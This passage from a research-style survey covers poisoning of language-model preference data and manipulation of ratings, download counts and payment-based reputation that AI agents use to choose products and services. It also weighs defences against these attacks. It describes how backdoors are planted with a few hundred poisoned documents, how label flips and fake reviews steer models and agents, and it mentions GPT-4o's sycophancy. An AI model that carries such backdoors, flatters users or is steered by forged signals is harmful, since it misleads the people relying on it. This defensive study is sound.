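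The attacker must then find a small set of flips whose effects add up to the desired change. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, but Yang and colleagues give two methods that find good ones under certain conditions. They also prove that the attacker needs at least *G*/(2β) flips, where *G* is the strength with which the clean data would pull the model away from the attacker's target. This is because the features are scaled so that **v** has length at most 2, which limits each flip's contribution to 2β. If *G* is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. This attacker can reverse any label in the dataset, whereas someone with fake accounts can only add ratings of answers the model has given.

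### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Large providers collect more ratings, which makes them safer if an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of poisoned ratings is enough. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share mattered more than the number. When they trained twice on data with 3 per cent poison, the backdoor was weaker than after training once on data with 5 per cent, although the model had seen more poisoned examples in total. But they never changed the size of the dataset, so the number of distinct poisoned examples and their share always rose together. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false preferences needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

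In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for other stages of training. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text plus a few poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. In later training on example conversations, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers didn't test preference tuning, but Hillel and colleagues saw the same pattern there in their multiple-choice tests.

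The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because only some clean examples counteract the attack. Suppose each false rating about a subject pushes the model one step towards the falsehood, each honest rating about it pushes the model one step back, and other ratings have no effect. Among a million honest ratings, an obscure subject might receive 100, so 101 false ones would outweigh them. A popular subject with 50,000 honest ratings would take 50,001. If the service grows tenfold and its users' interests stay the same, the number of false ratings needed grows about tenfold for both subjects, which matches the theory. If the extra ratings all concern other subjects, neither number changes.

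This fits the experiments fairly well. The clean text in Souly and colleagues' main tests hardly ever contained the trigger phrase, so adding more of it did not contradict the poisoned examples. In their later training tests, they increased only the number of harmless conversations and kept the number of examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned ones. Hillel and colleagues also suspect that ordinary feedback has little effect on the injected falsehood because most of it is about other things. The low limit in Yang and colleagues' theorem likewise depends on *G*, which measures how strongly the clean data opposes the attacker's target, and not directly on the amount of data. A large provider is therefore better protected on subjects that many people rate than on obscure ones.

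### Limiting what accounts contribute

The simplest defence is to cap the number of ratings per account. As on leaderboards, this works better if each account costs more. If only paying subscribers' ratings counted and a subscription cost $20, the 400 accounts in the earlier example would cost $8,000 instead of $40, though the provider would learn only from people who can pay. A separate cap per subject would restrict an attacker who targets one subject more than an honest enthusiast who rates answers about many.

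Trust-weighted feedback multiplies each example's effect on training by the trust score of the account that supplied it. Trust could start with paid annotators, or with customers whose identity the provider has checked, and spread from them to other accounts. As with product ratings, the method helps least when no trusted person has rated anything on the subject.

A provider can also have trusted raters judge a sample of each account's answers and discard accounts that disagree with them too often. Suppose honest users agree with trusted raters 70 per cent of the time, and the provider drops accounts that agree on four or fewer out of ten ratings. It would wrongly drop 4.7 per cent of honest accounts and catch every account whose ten ratings are all false. But an attacker whose accounts each give two false ratings and eight ordinary ones would lose only 19 per cent of them. To get 4,000 false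 ratings past the filter, this attacker would need about 2,500 accounts, roughly six times the 400 needed without it. The filter is also expensive for the provider and would tend to remove people whose needs differ from those of the trusted raters.

Filtering by text alone is less promising against a careful attacker. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their planted answers closely resembled the originals, which makes them hard to detect automatically.

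None of the poisoning studies above tested account caps, trust weights or disagreement filters against coordinated or careless raters in preference tuning. The calculations show how caps and filters should work, but not how well they would protect a trained model.

### Training methods that tolerate false labels

Another approach leaves the false labels in the data and changes how the model learns from them. If each label is wrong with a known probability ε, independently of the others, the developer can correct for this exactly. Let ℓ be the model's error on the recorded preference and ℓ′ its error on the reverse. Training then minimises

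[(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′]/(1 − 2ε)

which on average equals the error on the true preference. The correction relies on the mistakes being random. If an attacker supplies 200 of 10,000 labels, ε is 0.02 overall, but it may be close to 1 on the attacker's chosen subject. A correction for 2 per cent errors would leave the false answers there almost untouched.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, note that existing robust methods mainly address random noise or shifts in people's preferences, and propose a defence against deliberately chosen flips. Like their attack, it relies on the fact that the effect of a flip doesn't depend on the state of the model. The developer gives each pair an impact score, β times the length of **v**, which is the same whether or not someone has reversed the label. In the method called Trim-K, the developer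 removes the *K* pairs with the highest scores, where *K* is the largest number of flips it expects, and trains on the rest without trying to identify the false labels. A softer version keeps the high-impact pairs but gives them less weight.

If there are *N* pairs, *S* is the total score of the removed pairs and δ is the highest score among those that remain, Yang and colleagues guarantee that the gradient, the direction and size of the push that training gives the model, differs from that of ordinary DPO on the full clean data by at most

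(*K*δ + *S*)/*N* + *K*δ/(*N* − *K*)

The first term accounts for the honest information lost to trimming, and the second accounts for flips among the remaining pairs. The guarantee holds for any set of at most *K* flips. Under further assumptions, the trained model also stays within a fixed distance of the model that clean data would have produced, however long training lasts.

The assumptions are demanding. The model must be log-linear, but a real language model's features also change as it learns. Training must stay within a bounded region, and the data must vary in every direction in which training moves the model. The developer must not underestimate *K*. The attacker is assumed only to reverse existing labels, but fake accounts also add new prompts and answers.

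The bound also doesn't show that Trim-K is more robust than ordinary DPO. In ordinary DPO, *K* flips can shift the gradient by at most *S*/*N*, which is already part of the bound for Trim-K. For example, if *N* is 10,000, *K* is 100, *S* is 150 and δ is 1, the bound is 0.035 with trimming and 0.015 without it. Trimming may still help in practice, because it discards less information than the bound allows for if the pairs it removes closely resemble those it keeps. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem does not rank the methods.

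Their experiments used 160,000 training pairs from the Reddit dataset and flipped 30 per cent of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each resulting model was from one trained on clean data, where zero means identical. When the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, trimming cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the best possible case for the defence, because those are the pairs that trimming removes. Against their own targeted attack, the best version of trimming reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118, compared with the same training without trimming. When fewer than 20 per cent of the labels were flipped, the information lost through trimming could outweigh the benefit. The flips served a common aim, as they would in a coordinated campaign, but the experiments did not assign them to accounts.

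Strategyproof learning instead aims to ensure that people can't get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Suppose five people want answers with a caution level of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 on a ten-point scale, and each is happier the closer the model comes to their own choice. If the developer uses the mean, 5.2, the last person can raise it by claiming to want 10. If the developer uses the median, 5, that exaggeration has no effect. The guarantee assumes that everyone's preferences lie along a single line, but few disagreements about a chatbot's answers do. It also assumes that each person reports once. If the last person opens four more accounts that all ask for 9, the median becomes 9, so a rule that makes lying pointless for each participant can still fail against Sybil accounts.

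### Separate data and tests before release

An attack is stronger if the same poisoned data reaches several stages of training. Rando and Tramèr's attack relied on the developer using the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues put the planted answers in the data for both the reward model and the initial training of the language model. They suggest using different data sources for the two.

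The researchers tested this by letting a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers. In the early rounds it rarely chose answers that mentioned the target, but it did choose them once most of the answers mentioned the target. This was only a simulation, since the researchers did not retrain the language model on those choices. Poisoning the reward model alone seemed likely to work only if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5 per cent of its answers. Separate sources help less against a coordinated group that contributes to both, so a provider that takes ratings from the public would do better to have its own staff or contractors supply the data for the other stage.

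Tests before release are the last chance to catch false feedback that got through. General tests are not enough, since poisoned reward models stayed accurate on ordinary prompts and poisoned chatbots kept their exam scores. A provider could look for subjects that suddenly received many ratings, train a second model without those ratings, and compare the two models' answers to open questions on the same subjects. It can do this only if it has recorded where each rating came from.

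Trials with users are hard to rig because an attacker can't choose who takes part, which also protects the ratings that X solicits for Community Notes. However, a trial that measures overall satisfaction is unlikely to reveal a falsehood about one obscure subject. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when the numbers looked good. It had noticed the sycophancy within days because it appeared in so many conversations. A model that recommended insecure code for one particular website might go unnoticed for much longer.

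## Ratings and download counts that AI agents rely on

AI agents that shop, install add-ons or hire other agents often see a rating, a review count or a download count beside each option. An attacker who only wants an agent to buy or install something can forge these numbers without changing the model, whereas forged training feedback changes the model for everyone who uses it.

### How strongly shopping agents respond to ratings

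*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested three AI models in a mock online shop. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges to separate the effect of these details from the appeal of the products. Each model made between 3,756 and 3,953 choices.

The researchers then fitted a formula in which raising a product's rating by Δ stars multiplies the odds that the model picks it by e^(βΔ). β was 4.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.3 for GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 has a 10 per cent chance of picking a product (odds of 1 to 9), an extra tenth of a star multiplies those odds by e^0.83, or 2.29, which raises the chance to 20.3 per cent. The table applies the same formula to other changes.

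| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 star higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Ten times as many reviews | 22.4% | 37.9% | 26.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Fake reviews change both a product's rating and its review count. In the earlier example, twenty fake five-star ratings raised a product with 100 ratings from 4.4 to 4.5. If GPT-4.1 had been choosing that product 10 per cent of the time, this would raise its share to 22.6 per cent. Three fake one-star ratings lowered the other product from 4.5 to about 4.4, which would cut a 10 per cent share to 4.6 per cent. Both estimates rely on the formula's assumption that a tenth of a star has the same effect anywhere on the scale.

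Badges influenced the models just as much when the products appeared in a plain text list instead of a web page. An instruction to ignore position and put price first made the models give more weight to price and less to the "Overall Pick" badge, so a user who states clear preferences can reduce the influence of endorsements. All three models date from 2025, and the researchers found that an update can sharply change which products a model favours, so current agents may respond more or less strongly to badges.

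Agents seem more sceptical of what sellers write about themselves. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft, AI agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors. Some businesses put invented claims in their descriptions, such as awards, reviews or more than 50,000 satisfied customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest businesses more.

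GPT-4.1 largely ignored sellers' boasts in one experiment and reacted more strongly than the other models to the shop's ratings in the other. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern makes sense if a model assumes that the shop has checked its own figures. This pattern makes forging the shop's figures more attractive to an attacker than writing a better advertisement.

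In the simulated market, reply speed as well as reputation affected which businesses the agents chose. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. A business that replied quickly could therefore win an order over a better one that took longer.

### Planted add-ons on ClawHub

Choosing an add-on is riskier than choosing a restaurant because the agent may run a stranger's code on its owner's computer. Security researchers demonstrated the danger twice on ClawHub in early 2026. O'Reilly used bot downloads to promote his harmless backdoor. Silverfort's researchers exploited a flaw in the download counter to record more than 20,000 fake downloads for an add-on, and their test agent picked it.

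ClawHub has since fixed the flaw. A working counter excludes downloads that never happened, but it still counts downloads by bots. To make the count useful to agents, the registry would also have to establish that the downloads came from different people, and even then the count would show only that the add-on was popular. Neither demonstration shows how often criminals have used the same methods.

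### A registry where any wallet can rate an agent

ClawHub has an owner who can repair the counter and delete fakes. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for AI agent registries that have no such owner. The registries run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together, and the first went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and any wallet (a blockchain account) can rate it for a small network fee. The software rejects ratings only from the agent's registered owner or operator, who can open another wallet and rate the agent from there.

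Each rating consists of a number and up to two labels that the reviewer makes up. Someone who looks up an agent chooses which reviewers to include, and the registry returns the average of their ratings. The standard includes a warning that an average over all reviewers is easy to manipulate, and it leaves others to work out which reviewers to trust. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, report that no system for judging reviewers exists yet.

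The average is very easy to manipulate because the registry accepts any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. An attacker can move the average of *n* ratings from *m* to τ with a single rating of (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Restricting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would stop this trick but would not make manipulation expensive. An agent with two ratings that average 85 reaches an average of 90 with one more rating of 100. Xiong and colleagues found that one top rating was enough to lift the median agent to 90 on each of the three blockchains they studied. That rating cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of the rating.

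A median would resist a single extreme rating better than a mean, but it works only if most ratings are honest. Rated agents on Base averaged 4.3 ratings each, so five fake ratings, costing about 1.4 cents in total, would outnumber a typical agent's honest ones.

Reviewers have used the same rating field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollars of revenue. An agent that averages all these values could prefer a business because someone entered its revenue in that field.

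### How many reviewers appear to be coordinated

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing this initial funding. For each reviewer, they looked up which wallet had first sent it money, then which wallet had first funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose money traced back to the same wallet, even if the reviewers were active on different blockchains. The data runs to 13 May 2026.

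| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged wallets gave nearly all the ratings. The largest groups gave many agents similar scores with the same labels, much like the accounts that star unrelated projects on GitHub. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

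Wallets funded from the same source may have different owners, because customers of a currency exchange can all receive their first coins from the exchange's wallet. Even wallets with one owner can be legitimate, as when a company openly uses several to check whether agents respond. The repetitive behaviour makes automation likely in the largest groups, but automated ratings are not always dishonest. The percentages are therefore better read as the share of reviewers whose independence is doubtful than as the share who committed fraud. The method can also miss attackers who fund each wallet from a different source.

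For agents rated by both flagged and other reviewers, the flagged ratings had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Most ratings on BNB Smart Chain fell between 70 and 80, and a bot that gives every agent 75 will lower the score of an agent that others rate highly. The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone tried to demote these agents.

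Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether manipulated scores led anyone to lose money. Many of the agents may have had few customers, since only 3 to 15 per cent of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

The researchers recommend that the registry use medians or trimmed means, limit the combined influence of wallets with the same funder, and tie each rating to a payment or a completed task. At least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain come with no evidence of either. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that agents commonly use to buy services.

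### Following payments from familiar providers

Payments are harder to fake than ratings only if the money goes to someone else. An attacker can pay its own service from a thousand wallets and reuse the money, losing only the fees. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present a reputation system that makes these circular payments useless. They work at Circle, the company behind USDC, the digital dollar that agents use for most service payments.

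Anduin uses payment records from x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request. The server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed payment. Anduin scores each new provider separately for each buyer, starting from the providers that the buyer has already paid.

Suppose an agent has paid $4 to a translation service and has never used a certain map service. Ana has paid $8 to each service, and Ben has paid $1 to each. Two paths therefore lead from the agent to the map service. Both go through the translation service first, then one goes through Ana and the other through Ben. The payments along a path limit how much trust it can carry.

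Suppose an attacker owns another map service and wants the agent to choose it. The attacker's fake buyers can pay this service any amount and get the money back, but these payments don't connect it to the agent unless the fake buyers also pay the translation service, which keeps the money. If they pay a total of *m* dollars to providers that the agent has used, all the trust that reaches the attacker's service must pass through those payments. The service's score therefore cannot exceed *m*, however many fake buyers the attacker has.

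Ramji and colleagues tested three ways to calculate the score:

- The maximum-flow rule, which builds on Bazaar, lets the agent's $4 support only $4 of trust in total. The honest map service scores 4.
- The summation rule lets every other buyer draw on the agent's full $4 separately. Ana contributes 4 and Ben contributes 1, for a score of 5.
- The amplified rule multiplies the agent's $4 by the number of buyers who have paid both services, and lets them share the result. Two buyers make $8 available, and the score is 8.

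The dataset contained 66.1 million payments on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers calculated scores from the 90 days to 21 June and then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. They could do this for 813 buyers.

The table compares Anduin with three simpler rules. Accuracy is the share of buyers whose next new provider was at the top of their list. The lists contained 381 candidates on average. The costs are for an attacker who wants to reach a given position in all 813 buyers' lists.

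| Rule | Accuracy | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Spending by those customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Anduin, summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

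The second rule is a simple form of collaborative filtering. Reaching first place under it cost $358, or 0.9 per cent of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent, compared with $8,259, or 20 per cent, under the amplified rule. Anduin therefore made first place 23 times as expensive with almost no loss of accuracy. Ramji and colleagues also report an accuracy of 23.6 per cent for the amplified rule, slightly better than collaborative filtering, but they weighted payments differently for that figure than for the costs.

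An attacker may not need to rank first for every buyer. If agents compare five options before choosing, getting into the top five for all of them costs 4 per cent of their spending. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could top that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3 per cent. Under collaborative filtering, this would have cost $1.86, so Anduin still helps, but the 20 per cent figure does not measure how well any single buyer is protected. The attacker also receives real services for the payments, which lowers the net cost if those services are useful.

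### Dishonest providers and short payment histories

Anduin's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer has already paid. An attacker could break this assumption by running a cheap, genuine service as a decoy, or by cheating the buyer once. Anduin records that the buyer paid but not whether the buyer was satisfied, so a provider that took the money and delivered nothing counts as familiar.

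The maximum-flow rule copes with this much better than the summation and amplified rules. Suppose the buyer has paid $1 to the decoy, and the attacker creates 100 fake buyers that each pay $1 to the decoy and $1 to the target. The attacker gets all of this money back and loses only the 200 fees, which total $3.40 at the researchers' average of 1.7 cents. Under the maximum-flow rule, the target gains at most 1 point, because the buyer's own $1 limits what passes through the decoy. Under the other two rules, it gains 100 points, because each additional fake buyer lets the attacker use the buyer's $1 again.

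The safest of the three rules in this situation is also the least accurate. Under it, no provider can score more than the buyer has spent, so many providers get the same score. Such ties occurred for 78 per cent of buyers. A marketplace could reduce the danger under the other two rules by letting buyers remove providers that disappointed them, but this would not help against a decoy that does good work.

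Most buyers also lack the history that Anduin needs. Of the 136,646 buyers active in the 90-day period, only 3,656 made another payment in the next 30 days, and the test included 813, or 0.6 per cent of the total. A buyer who has never paid anyone gets no scores. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved providers, but someone has to choose that list. A new provider also has no score until one of the buyers connected to the agent tries it.

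Even when a buyer has a history, a payment is weak evidence of quality, because agents usually pay before they see the result. In 51.1 per cent of the buyer–provider pairs, the buyer had paid only once, which does not show whether it was satisfied. Payments on several days are stronger evidence, and faking them takes time as well as money. When the researchers counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the amplified rule's accuracy rose to 25.5 per cent, the best result in the study.

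The accuracy test has the same limitation. It measures whether Anduin predicted which provider a buyer would pay next, not whether the buyer got good service. If many agents had paid the same fraudulent provider, ranking it first would have counted as a success.

### Limiting how much an agent can lose

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses buyers' verdicts as well as their payments. It limits how much money agents can risk with providers they have little reason to trust and blocks payments above that limit, but it doesn't rank providers.

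In AgentValve, each link shows how much trust, measured in money, one agent has placed in another. As in Bazaar, a payment reserves trust on the links between buyer and provider. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth the price. If the buyer complains, the reserved trust is permanently destroyed. A neutral verdict, or none before the deadline, releases the trust without adding a link. The provider always keeps the money, so the system limits future losses but does not refund past ones.

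Under AgentValve, the most that honest agents can lose at any moment is the total trust they have placed directly in dishonest ones. Trust among fake accounts, however large, does not raise this limit. In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, AgentValve's limit stayed the same, while rules that set spending limits by the number of good reviews allowed 10,000 times as much. Unlike Anduin, AgentValve does not require familiar providers to be honest, because any trust placed in a dishonest one already counts toward the possible loss.

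### Using false complaints to cut off an honest provider

Because complaints destroy trust permanently, an attacker can use them to cut off an honest provider from customers. Suppose Carl and Bob are honest providers, and strangers can reach Carl only through Bob, whose link to him is worth $200. The attacker first buys $200 of services from Bob and praises him, which creates a $200 link from the attacker to Bob. The attacker then buys $200 of services from Carl through Bob and falsely complains. Both links drop to zero. Carl has earned $200, but no stranger can pay him until somebody extends him new trust.

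Attackers have to pay honest agents before they can do this kind of damage. Zhang and colleagues prove that for each dollar attackers have paid to honest agents, false complaints can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents, where *H* is the maximum number of links the system allows in a route. In the example, the attacker paid $400 to destroy $200. A false complaint does more damage on a longer route because it removes trust from every link. On a network built from real Ethereum transactions, five simulated attackers using routes of up to eight links destroyed an average of $3.60 of trust per dollar paid, against a theoretical limit of $7.

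Shorter routes would reduce the damage but also block more honest payments. The bound is also a poor measure of the attacker's real losses. An attacker who wanted the services anyway has lost nothing, and the link created by the purchase remains even if Bob gives a refund.

An attacker can also block trust without complaining, by making a payment and then giving no verdict. The trust stays reserved until the deadline, and the attacker can reserve it again as soon as the system releases it. If the attacker pays another of their own accounts, each round costs only fees. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the solution to future work. A shorter deadline would shorten each blockage but give honest buyers less time to notice a bad service.

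Buyers may miss the deadline for giving a verdict. An agent that bought faulty code might not discover the fault for weeks. By then the system has treated its silence as a neutral verdict and released the trust, so the provider can cheat somebody else. The limit on losses applies only to a single moment, so total losses from repeated fraud can exceed it. Attackers can also earn trust on small jobs before cheating on large orders.

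AgentValve needs a dense network of past dealings, which does not exist yet. The Ethereum network in the test had 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, and for 44 per cent of the test payments, no combination of routes had enough trust. Even with routes of up to ten links, the system approved only half of the payments. It approved nearly all payments on larger artificial networks with more links per account. New providers can buy their first trust from designated honest accounts, the equivalent of seeds, by paying a fee equal to the trust they receive. The fee makes fake providers expensive, but honest newcomers have to pay it too.

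AgentValve's checks cost between 4 and 21 cents for the simplest payment on Ethereum. The median x402 payment in the Anduin data was one cent, so AgentValve would suit larger purchases better unless it ran on a much cheaper blockchain.

### Rating agents by their results

A buyer's verdict in AgentValve is positive, neutral or negative. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes collecting more detail. Each agent would regularly report how many times it had called every other agent for each kind of task, how many calls succeeded, and the quality, speed, cost and safety of the results. It would send only totals, so the contents of the tasks could stay private.

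Krishanamachari and Rajesh's ranking method, AgentRank-UC, applies the idea behind PageRank to two networks, one recording how often agents choose each other and the other how well the chosen agents performed. Older reports gradually lose influence. The combined ranking can distinguish agents that are merely popular from those that do good work, which payments alone cannot do. They report that in simulations it did better than rankings based on only one of the networks and resisted Sybil-style manipulation. Unlike Anduin, they did not test it on records from a working market.

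The extra information is useful only if agents report honestly, and a false report costs much less than a payment to a stranger. The proposal therefore requires signed reports, gives more weight to agents that have verified their identity or put down a deposit, and temporarily limits the influence of new accounts. Agents can also confirm how many calls they received, and the operator would audit 1 to 5 per cent of the caller–provider–task combinations in each reporting period.

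If periods last an hour and the operator audits a random 1 per cent of combinations in each, it has a 21 per cent chance of checking a particular combination within a day and an 82 per cent chance within a week. An audit can easily expose a caller that invents calls, but two accomplices can make real calls to each other, confirm the correct number and report that every one went well. To detect this, the operator would need to judge the quality of the work or notice a group of agents that suddenly call one another much more often. The accomplices could avoid the second check by increasing their calls slowly and also calling honest agents. If those agents charge for their work, the attackers once again have to pay strangers.
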